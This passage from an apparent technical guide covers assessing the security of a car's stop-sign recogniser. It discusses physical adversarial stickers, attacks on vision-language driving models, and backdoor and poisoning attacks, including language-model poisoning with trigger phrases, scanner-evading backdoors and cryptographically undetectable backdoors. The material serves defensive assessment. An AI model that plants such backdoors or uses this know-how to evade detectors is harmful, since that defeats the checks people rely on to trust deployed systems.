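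PyRAT, which came third in the competition and gave no incorrect answers, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the arithmetic that the computer actually performs, and cites a certifier that has itself been formally verified. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor should run two independent verifiers on the model file that the car will use, and also attack the certified images.

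### Deciding what to prove

Someone has to define a property mathematically before a verifier can prove it. This was possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead" is a range of numbers. Nobody can define "a picture that contains a stop sign" as a range of pixel values. Assessors instead prove that images close to a labelled photograph get the same label as the photograph. These proofs do not cover images that are further from the photographs tested, such as a picture of a different sign.

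Proof works better for components with a few meaningful inputs, which are common in aircraft and industrial plants. For the competition, the aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how long a machine part will last. One required property is that the estimate moves in the right direction as certain readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 problems posed for these networks, proving the required property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

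Even a well-chosen property may be too narrow. The ACAS Xu proofs concerned single pieces of advice, but a real aircraft turns and, a second later, receives new advice for its new situation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies straight ahead. Working backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same height, they found some that could begin with the aircraft safely apart. In those cases, the original networks failed to keep them apart.

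## Starting from hazards of the whole system

The ACAS Xu networks could give acceptable advice at each moment and still fail to keep two aircraft apart. In other cases, a learned component gives a wrong output that harms nobody, because the rest of the system corrects it or never uses it. System-safety engineers therefore work backwards from accidents.

Comparing two possible stickers on the stop sign shows why the order matters. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, needs about 16 metres to stop, and normally detects the sign from 40 metres before the stop line. Sticker A hides the sign everywhere except between 30 and 25 metres. It fools the network in 88% of the images, but the recogniser gets ten good images in those five metres, twice as many as it needs, and the car stops in time. Sticker B works only from 40 to 15 metres, so it fools just 63% of the images. The recogniser then needs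 another 2.3 metres to collect five good images in a row, and even if the car brakes at once, it crosses the line at about 23 km/h. A team that ranked the stickers by images fooled would put A first, although only B prevents the car from stopping in time.

Errors that look trivial in the laboratory can also be serious in use. If a detector mistakes a picture of a stop sign on an advertising hoarding for a real one, a test might count that as one false detection among thousands. On a motorway, with a lorry close behind, the same mistake could make the car brake and cause a crash.

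The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) argues that learned perception will never be perfect, because cameras cannot see through fog, training data always has gaps, and learning favours common cases over rare ones. The design therefore has to allow for errors. Engineers decide how much risk is tolerable for the whole system, allocate a share to each component, and add safeguards, such as a second type of sensor, until the total risk is low enough. The system should also act cautiously when it is unsure. For example, if a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and get a closer look.

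Attacking individual components is still useful. The National Academies want the catalogue of situations that a system must handle to include attacks, and want every learned component tested for robustness. They also want components to report their uncertainty accurately, so that predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Cautious behaviour depends on that number, so a car may not slow down if a sticker makes its network confidently wrong.

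### STPA-Sec on the stop-sign recogniser

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts describe a system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then look for ways a command could be dangerous even if every part works as designed. STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attacks. Engineers have applied it to autonomous vehicles and medical devices, according to *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

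The team first names the *losses* it will not accept, such as death or injury. It then identifies the *hazards* that could lead to them. One is that the car approaches a stop line too fast to stop while the driver relies on it to brake. Another is that the car brakes hard for no reason with a vehicle close behind.

Next, the team draws the *control structure*. The driver-assistance system commands the brakes based on the car's speed and the recogniser's detections. The driver can override it with the pedals. At a higher level, the supplier controls the recogniser by retraining it, and the carmaker controls which version each car runs. A diagram of the car alone would omit the supplier and the update server, so the team would miss poisoning and false updates.

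For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time or end it too soon. These cases are called *unsafe control actions*. The team then works backward from each one to find *attack scenarios* that could cause it.

| Brake command | When this is unsafe | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car nears a stop line and the driver does nothing | Tape over the sign, or a confidence threshold of 0.9999 |
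| Given needlessly | The road is clear and a lorry is close behind | A stop sign printed on a hoarding |
| Late | At 50 km/h, less than 16 metres remain | A sticker that works only at long range, or an input that slows the network |
| Ended too soon | The car is still rolling towards the line | A sticker that works only at close range |

The last row depends on a detail of the hand-written code. A sticker that works only in the final ten metres is dangerous if the driver-assistance system releases the brakes when the detections stop, but harmless if the system keeps braking until the car has stopped or the driver presses the accelerator. Someone who tested the network alone would have no reason to check which of these the code does.

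The final step turns the findings into *constraints* on the design, such as "once the car starts braking for a sign, a lost detection must not release the brakes". Meeting this constraint may take only a few lines of code, whereas retraining the network to resist close-range stickers could take months and might not work.

STPA-Sec lists scenarios but doesn't measure how easy each one is to carry out, and the list depends on what the team can imagine. It also requires knowledge of the whole system. A supplier that sells the same recogniser to six carmakers doesn't know how each car uses the detections, so it can complete only part of the analysis.

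### False data in medical devices

Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD to automate the parts of STPA-Sec that need security expertise. Their main example is a blood glucose management system. A meter takes a reading every five minutes and sends it to a phone, a model in the cloud predicts the insulin dose, and a pump or the patient delivers it. An attacker who alters the readings on their way to the model can cause a wrong dose without tampering with the model itself. The risk is hard to foresee because patients and clinics often connect devices from several manufacturers after buying the software.

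An analyst gives SAMD the control structure, a description of the device, its machine-learning technique and the known attacks on that technique. SAMD searches the device's documents for technologies such as Bluetooth or an operating system. It looks up each one in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, and takes the ten most recent entries. The language model GPT-4o then judges whether each flaw would let someone insert or change data. For the flaws that remain, it writes an attack scenario in five fixed stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

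Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The devices recommend insulin doses, measure bone density, detect diabetic eye disease, assess embryos, and measure pulse and breathing from video. SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents. It collected 165 flaws and kept 57. A manual check confirmed 36 of the 57 (63%), 14 of which had no patch. A check of 22 of the 108 rejected flaws found none relevant, but a sample that small cannot rule out a dozen relevant ones among the 108.

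The reported accuracy for the attack scenarios is 95.3%. Two other language models judged the scenarios, and a scenario counted as correct only if both approved every step. The 95.3% is the average of the scores for five devices: 100% for four of them and 76.5% for the eye-disease device. This average gives the embryo device, with one scenario, the same weight as the eye-disease device, with 17. Across all 36 scenarios, the accuracy is about 89%.

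SAMD needed at most 192 seconds per device, while analyzing the eye-disease device by hand would take an estimated 5.5 hours. This speed makes it useful for a first draft, and Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review. They did not attack any device, so "correct" means the judges found a scenario plausible. SAMD partly reverses the logic of STPA-Sec, because it starts with published software flaws and works forward to their effects on the patient. It would miss an attack that needs no such flaw, such as holding a false picture in front of a camera.

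A written scenario also cannot show how the harm would develop. Each insulin dose changes the next glucose readings, so the system might recover from one false value but not from a small error repeated every five minutes. Testing that would require a simulated patient who responds to the doses.

### When a fooled network still stops the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran such tests for cars in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four object detectors still found the sign. They then used these detection rates to simulate a car approaching the sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. One pattern hid the sign in 71% of images on average, but no attack made the car cross the stop line.

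The car had a *tracker*, software that follows an object from image to image and keeps track of it when detection briefly fails. To cause a violation, an attack had to make the tracker lose the sign before the car reached its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. Under one of the attacks, the car still detected the sign in 90% of images between 15 and 20 metres. The attacks worked mostly at long range, where the car could miss the sign without committing a violation.

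Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances between first detection and the braking point, and weighted each apparent size of the sign by how often it occurs in a real approach. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For one detector, the attack's success per image rose only from 41% to 62%, but violations at 35 miles per hour went from no runs to every run.

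The original attacks sometimes caused violations too. When the car braked gently, one attack caused them in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Apollo and 50% with those of Autoware, two widely used driving systems. It caused none when the car braked hard. A pattern printed on a T-shirt to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs without any redesign. The simulation may also have underestimated the danger, because it dropped detections at random. A real sticker is more likely to fail or succeed for many images in a row, and a tracker drops an object after many consecutive misses.

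In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models sold in the United States. They used surrogate models to generate patterns for three published attacks, then put the patterns on stop signs and speed-limit signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign display. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

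Sign memory may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it and waited for up to a minute. Three of the four models still remembered the sign and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every point where the car could memorise it. If the approach has m such stretches and the attack succeeds in them at rates f₁ to fₘ, then the chances of success over the whole approach are:

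hiding a real sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds on 3% of approaches, because it must work in every stretch, and a fake sign succeeds on 97%, because it needs to work in only one. An average success rate per image would give 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied such formulas to three hiding attacks made with full knowledge of the detector, average success fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%. On unfamiliar detectors, one set of attacks had an estimated success rate of 64% for fake signs and 12% for hiding real ones. A carmaker that adds sign memory therefore needs to take needless braking more seriously.

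The formulas multiply the rates as if the stretches were independent. If a sticker works for the whole approach on cloudy days and never on sunny ones, and half the days are cloudy, it hides the sign on 50% of approaches, not the 3% the formulas give. Memory also cannot fully explain why attacks failed on real cars, since the only car that was fooled had memory and the only car without it was never fooled. Many of the patterns may have failed because they did not carry over from the surrogate models.

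The road tests took place on a rooftop car park in sunshine, at 5 miles per hour. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, rather than less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour, so it had far more chances to detect the sign. An attack counted as successful if the sign did not appear on the car's display, and the tests did not cover braking. The results are good evidence that a sticker taken from a published paper will not fool most cars, but weaker evidence about an attacker who buys one of the cars and uses it to refine a sticker.

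### Tests in which the car drives itself

In an *open-loop* test, the model receives recorded images, and its outputs don't affect which images come next. *PhysPatch* (2025), for example, attacked models using the first frame of each of 1,000 driving scenes. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's outputs steer the car and so change the next image. Errors can then build up, but the car may also recover from them.

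These tests need a baseline without attacks, because if a model usually fails without one, a crash under attack is weak evidence that the attack caused it. *Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language driving models in the CARLA simulator. With no attacker, the models successfully completed between 3% and 13% of the routes. A second language model had to translate their output into steering and braking, and the choice of that second model noticeably changed the results.

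*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulated attacks included blur caused by sound waves, stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that add ghost objects. They targeted only the cameras, but cut the models' driving scores by up to 99%, and even intermittent attacks caused severe failures.

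The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of the route, hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 38.4. But a car that notices the attack and parks safely after 1% of the route scores 1. A low score may therefore reflect danger or excessive caution, so an assessor should report collisions separately. The study also used only one route, which was 1.1 kilometres long.

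In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed adversarial posters on a simulated bus shelter and a billboard. Three vision-language models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 74% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the posters. The failures lasted six to eight frames in a row on average. With frames half a second apart, that is roughly three to four seconds, long enough to defeat a filter that requires the same output over several frames. The study reports the models' recommendations but no crash rate.

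The attack in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) diverts a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses, without causing a crash. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns on a screen on the back of their own vehicle. The patterns pull the victim's car to the left or right, while a rear camera records its response and a program selects the next pattern. In simulation, the attack led each of two driving models to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The hijacked cars braked hard less often than unattacked cars on the same routes, so passengers might not notice anything wrong. A test that checked only for collisions would have recorded no failure, but a team that began by listing possible losses could have included "the passenger arrives somewhere an attacker chose".

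Sun and colleagues also show how a step-by-step success rate can understate the danger. About a quarter of the pattern changes failed to turn the car in the intended direction, but 87% of the hijacks succeeded because the attacker could see each failure and correct it. The evidence from real hardware is much weaker because it comes from small model cars indoors.

The recogniser's five-image rule creates another such case. An attacker who could disturb every fifth image, perhaps by electronic interference with the camera, would fool the recogniser on only 20% of images but prevent every warning.

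Attack success rates can also be meaningless. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a randomly textured patch had a 100% "attack success rate" against one driving model, although collision rates did not change for any of the models tested. Assessors should always include a harmless sticker of the same size as a control.

### Containing the errors

If a network will always make some errors, the carmaker can try to keep them from causing accidents by adding a monitor that checks for attacks, a second source of information, or fixed limits on what the car may do.

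Sahu and colleagues propose a monitor that compares overlapping views from three cameras with one another, and each set of images with the previous set. It labels the scene as normal or as one of the three attacks they studied. They acknowledge that stronger, adaptive attacks on such detectors are possible but argue that these may not be feasible against a real-time system. Earlier defences have been broken, which is a good reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

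False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. A monitor that checks 20 sets of images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise 72 false alarms an hour. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, and if every alarm stops the car, an attacker can stop it by triggering the monitor. The National Academies recommend a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs in each learned component, but warn that such detectors are imperfect too. Engineers estimate the detectors' error rates from known examples. Nobody can check before deployment that these examples represent what the system will meet, and an attacker will look for inputs they don't represent.

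A second sensor helps only if it can supply the missing information. Radar can detect a stationary lorry that the camera has missed, but it cannot read a stop sign, so a map of stop signs is more useful for the recogniser. The carmaker must then decide what the car does when the camera and the map disagree. If the car brakes when either source reports a sign, an attacker has to defeat both to hide a sign but only one to fake it. If it brakes only when both agree, the reverse is true. A sensible compromise might be to warn the driver if either source reports a sign and brake automatically only if both do.

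Conventional limits involve a similar trade-off. If hand-written code caps automatic braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, a fake sign is less likely to cause a rear-end collision. But the car then needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 16, so a sticker that delays detection becomes more dangerous. In the 2023 simulation, the original attack likewise succeeded only when the car braked gently.

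Ordinary safety margins stop some attacks. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), an attacker sends false data to cars that share what their sensors detect. In simulation, hiding a vehicle led to two collisions, at 12 and 13 km/h. Other attempts failed because a phantom car was too far ahead to matter, the hidden vehicle reappeared between attacked frames, or the victim had plenty of room to brake.

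The driver is the last safeguard against this fault, but a rather poor one. When the recogniser misses a sign, the car does nothing, so a driver who has come to rely on the warning gets no signal to take over.

### When one attack defeats both channels

Redundancy is valuable because independent failures rarely coincide. If the recogniser and the map each independently miss one sign in a thousand, both miss the same sign one time in a million. If one in twenty of the recogniser's misses has a cause that also makes the map miss the sign, both miss about one sign in 20,000, which is fifty times as often. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, prove a similar result for cyberattacks and hardware faults in connected cars: a joint failure becomes more likely as the two become more dependent on each other. Their evidence comes from mathematical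 analysis and simulation, so it gives no figure for a real car. Deliberate attacks may have no fixed rate of joint failure, because the attacker can look for a shared cause.

Some shared causes of failure are easy to find. If two cameras run the same network, a sticker that makes one miss a sign will probably make the other miss it too. Replacing one network with a different design gives limited protection, since attacks often carry over between networks with similar training. An intruder on the update server could change both the model and the map.

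Others are less obvious. Suppose the carmaker keeps its map current by deleting any sign that passing cars no longer report. A sticker that stays up for several weeks would first hide the sign from the cameras and then remove it from the map. The carmaker could prevent this by requiring a person or the road authority to confirm each deletion.

Separate sensors may also share a weakness in the software that combines them. When Sahu and colleagues attacked driving models, the other sensors worked normally throughout, but the attacks still succeeded. A single network processed all the data, and no separate channel could stop the car when the camera images made no sense. A backup is more convincing if it has its own sensor, software and authority to brake.

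Even then, an attacker can target both channels. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, reports that coordinated attacks on several sensors can create convincing phantom objects that single-sensor defences do not detect. These attacks take more equipment and skill than placing a sticker, so redundancy still makes attacks harder. An assessor should test the channels together as well as separately, using at least one attack designed to defeat both.

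## Whether poisoned training data can be detected

A tester can photograph and reproduce a sticker on a sign, but doesn't know the trigger for a poisoned recogniser, which may pass every road test until someone shows it that trigger. Assessors disagree about how to deal with this. Some use tools that search the finished model for hidden behaviour, since a carmaker often has nothing else to examine. Others reply that such tools will miss some backdoors, and that only control of the data and the training process gives real assurance.

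Whether poisoned training data can be detected depends largely on who the attacker is. An outsider who can only upload photographs has far less freedom to hide a backdoor than the supplier that trains the network.

### How poisoning changes a model

Training lowers the total loss across all the examples, regardless of who supplied them. With the yellow-square backdoor, the network can reduce its loss on the falsely labelled stop signs by learning to classify a sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. Few other photographs contain such a square, so this rule barely affects other predictions, and accuracy on ordinary test images stays about the same.

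An attacker who only wants to degrade the model can attach random labels to many photographs. This is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs falls. In *targeted* poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misread one particular input, such as the sign at one junction. Unlike a backdoor attack, this doesn't require the attacker to alter the sign.

False labels can expose the attack, since a reviewer will probably notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. The attacker can avoid this by adding yellow squares to photographs of real speed-limit signs and keeping the correct labels. The network learns to treat the square as evidence of a speed limit, and the attacker later puts one on a stop sign to make the network misread it. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes an attack on image networks that needs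 no false labels, and Vassilev and colleagues give such "clean-label" backdoors their own identifier (NISTAML.021).

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, used a yellow sticky note on a stop sign as the trigger. The attacker in the paper is a company that trains a network for a customer, who accepts the network if it does well on photographs the company has never seen. The customer also specifies the network's structure, so the company cannot add a second network to look for the note. It has to poison the training data so that the first network learns to respond to the note.

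The resulting network recognised the note reliably and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it would have passed the customer's check. The attack also survived when Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored network to read Swedish signs. The retrained network performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. The stop-sign supplier could therefore inherit a backdoor from a network it downloaded as a starting point, even if all its own photographs were clean.

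### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer because an attacker would have to supply more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

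The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. When it worked, the models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. Smaller experiments on two other backdoors, one of which made a model switch from English to German, had similar results. Further training on clean text only slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

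In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the words and word fragments in a popular training set with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors. Getting such material into a training set also seems feasible. A 2023 paper led by Nicholas Carlini, cited by Souly and colleagues, concluded that attackers could in practice alter parts of the public web from which developers collect their data.

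None of these numbers applies directly to a sign recogniser. A small network may need more examples than a large one to learn the same backdoor. The trigger in the language experiments was an exact string of characters, whereas a yellow square looks different in every photograph. Labelled image sets are also much smaller than the text sets used to train language models. A widely used German traffic-sign dataset has 39,209 training photographs in 43 classes, or about 900 per class, so 250 poisoned ones would make up more than a quarter of an average class. *BadNets* is better evidence that sign classifiers can learn a backdoor, but its attacker controlled the whole training run.

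An assessor should probably ask how many photographs an attacker could insert, as well as what share of the dataset they would make up. The supplier can measure the danger for its own network by planting a harmless backdoor in copies of its dataset. It could use 10, 30, 100 and 300 photographs in different copies, then train a network on each to see how many it takes for the trigger to work. That would replace some of the guesswork in the feasibility rating for poisoning, and the poisoned networks would be useful later for testing scanners.

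### Searching the finished model

Most of the evidence on testing finished models comes from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like the carmaker, buy or download them and cannot see the original training data.

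*Trigger reconstruction*, or trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful method. It starts with clean photographs of stop signs and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network misread all of them, usually by following gradients as an attacker would. In a network without a backdoor, the patch might have to cover a quarter of the sign. If a patch covering 3% is enough, the network has probably learned a shortcut. The tool repeats the search for other classes and flags any suspiciously small patch. A tester can then print the patch and stick it on a real sign to check whether the network misreads it.

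The search takes much longer for an object detector because it examines many areas of each image. Several existing scanners needed 50 hours per model on average, while the contest allowed ten minutes. A tool called ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising areas. It looks only for patches. This suits the recogniser because an attacker can easily attach a patch to a sign but can't repaint the whole scene.

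*Weight analysis* examines a network's parameters without running the network on any images. In one version, a team trains a detector on many networks, some clean and some with backdoors, to tell them apart by patterns in their parameters. This is fast, but it requires a good collection of comparable networks. It works best on small models and much less well on large ones, where a backdoor leaves only a faint statistical trace.

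Other tools examine *activations*, the intermediate values a network computes while it processes an input. One TrojAI team found that backdoored image classifiers tended to have a shortcut in which neurons in the early layers fired together with neurons in the late ones. Another approach, called STRIP, checks individual images by blending each one with several others and measuring how much the network's answers vary. Blending makes an ordinary stop sign hard to recognise, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's answer, so unusually steady answers suggest that the image contains a trigger.

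### What TrojAI found

The test teams, led by NIST, trained clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted detectors that estimated the probability that each secret model contained a backdoor. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table below gives the best AUC from trigger reconstruction and related methods in each round.

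| Type of model | Rounds | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Text classifiers and similar models | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents in a simple simulated world | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The scores for object detectors are encouraging for the carmaker, but about half the models in those rounds contained backdoors. Suppose that only one delivered model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones and, most likely, the one with the backdoor. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. A clean scan would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. Both results are useful, but an alarm should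 lead to further tests before any accusation against the supplier.

Some of the false alarms occurred because clean networks can learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts in the same way as a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and list them among the complications of detection. For the carmaker, they are hardly false alarms, because if a small patch reliably hides stop signs from a network, the network is vulnerable whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

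Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. When the test teams ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did poorly, although some later ones did better. The detectors were particularly sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A carmaker that buys a scanner should therefore first test it on networks similar to its supplier's, including some in which the carmaker has planted backdoors.

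An attacker can make detection harder by accepting a less reliable backdoor. In the language-model round, the four best detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The sample was small, and in a round on question answering the median loss was less than 0.05. Still, a backdoor that works half the time may be enough for an attacker who can put squares on hundreds of signs. TrojAI's own researchers also designed GRASP, a way of training backdoors that evades gradient-based trigger reconstruction. The contest mostly tested simple attacks, so its scores probably overstate how well detectors would work against a determined attacker.

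A carmaker that finds a backdoor may want to remove it and keep the model. A team from SRI International trained a repair tool on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The tool corrects the activations as each image passes through the network. With the tool, attacks on the test models succeeded 7% of the time and ordinary accuracy was at least 96%. With a simple method that deletes weights, attacks succeeded 24% of the time and accuracy fell much more. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

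### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There are mathematical limits on what a scanner can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest supplier that trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly and make the classifier give the answer they want. Goldwasser and colleagues prove for two situations that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can reveal the backdoor without the key.

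A supplier can hide a backdoor from an assessor who can run the model but cannot look inside it. The method uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. The supplier adds a hidden check to the network. If the least significant digits of the pixel values contain a valid signature for the rest of the picture, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it behaves normally. Finding even one input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ would require forging a signature. This works for any model, but an assessor who has the model file could still look for the hidden check.

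The other result is stronger because it holds even when the assessor has the complete model and all the training data. It applies to simple models that start by combining their inputs using random numbers. The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws those random numbers from a rigged source. To tell the rigged numbers from properly drawn ones, the assessor would have to efficiently solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Depending on the model, that problem is related either to lattices or to finding a hidden pattern in noisy data.

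Such a backdoor would also be a problem for robustness certificates. No efficient verifier could certify the honest model without also certifying the backdoored copy, because certifying only the honest model would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

Testing finished models can still be useful despite this result. The stronger proof covers two simple kinds of model, not the deep networks a carmaker would use to find signs. A signature in the least significant digits of an image's pixel values would also be unlikely to survive printing, distance and a camera lens, so the attacker would have to alter the digital image inside the car. But the theorem does show that a clean scan alone is not enough to clear a supplier the carmaker has reason to distrust.

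The carmaker has several options that don't depend on finding the backdoor. It can supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the supplier used them and followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training does, and this only works if there is an agreed procedure, which there may not be if the supplier also provides the expertise. The carmaker can also train the model for a few more rounds, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this. Adding noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can disable a backdoor triggered by small enough changes to the input, but a supplier that knows about the noise can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

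An outsider who only contributes data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that false labels cannot plant a backdoor with this kind of secrecy, because training on poisoned examples is itself a way of learning which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and learn the same rule. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as a check for a secret signature. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted the theory.

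The theorem covers reconstructing the rule from examples of triggers, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who design the training images themselves around the trigger. The carmaker would mainly use it after an incident. If investigators had collected enough signs that the recogniser misread, along with similar signs that it read correctly, the supplier could work out which pattern the attacker had trained it to respond to and block that pattern.

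### Training on separate partitions

A supplier that doesn't trust all its photographs can train in a way that limits the influence of each one. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into separate parts and train one network on each. All the networks then vote on every new image. A fixed formula assigns each photograph to a part based only on its contents, so an attacker who adds one photograph can't move the other photographs between parts and affects only one network.

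Suppose there are 250 networks, and 180 vote "stop", 40 vote "speed limit" and 30 vote for other signs. In the worst case, an added photograph makes one network switch from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 140 votes by two. The number of additions or deletions that cannot change the result is:

(180 − 40 − 1) / 2, rounded down = 69

The 1 is there in case the rules award a tie to "speed limit". After 69 changes, "stop" still leads by 111 to 109, and one more change could produce a tie. An altered photograph counts as one deletion and one addition, because it may move to a different partition, so the guarantee covers only 34 altered photographs. If the attacker can change labels but not images, a variant of the method assigns photographs to partitions by image alone, and the guarantee covers 69 changed labels.

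Levine and Feizi tested both methods on the German traffic-sign dataset. The last column gives the number of changes each method could tolerate for at least half of the test images.

| Changes covered | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or deleted photographs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Added or deleted photographs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Changed labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
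| Changed labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Using more networks allows larger guarantees in principle, but leaves each one less training data. With 100 partitions, a network gets about nine photographs of each kind of sign, which is far too few. The method for changed labels avoids most of this problem because all the networks share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. It therefore depends on those images being trustworthy, and photographs from a public dataset are not trustworthy.

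*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that these certificates also cover backdoors if the trigger would not fool networks trained without poisoned data. An assessor could add a trigger, such as a yellow square, to the test photographs and count the networks' votes.

As it stands, the method is too inaccurate and needs too much computation for the car. An accuracy of 89.2% means more than one error in ten, and running 250 networks on thirty images a second means 7,500 runs a second. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the method by using each photograph in several networks, and obtains larger guarantees. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible if the conjecture holds and the networks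 learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Further progress may therefore have to come mostly from networks that need fewer photographs.

The supplier could also assign all of a contributor's photographs to the same partition. A vote of 180 to 40 would then withstand up to 69 malicious contributors, however many photographs each uploaded. This guarantee would be useful only if the dataset's operators made it difficult for one person to open 70 accounts.

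### Assessing the stop-sign recogniser

An assessor can begin by listing everything that went into the model and who could have changed it. For the recogniser, the list might look like this:

| Source | Who could tamper with it | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the supplier's test cars | Drivers, labellers and engineers | Signed files and a second labeller |
| Public dataset | Anyone with an account | A fixed copy and a limit on uploads per person |
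| Photographs from customers' cars | Car owners and anyone who alters a sign | Comparison of several cars' images of the same sign |
| Downloaded starting network | Its publisher or anyone who breaks into the repository | A trusted publisher, a scan, or training from scratch |
| Training computers | The supplier's staff and intruders | Access logs and a repeat of the training |

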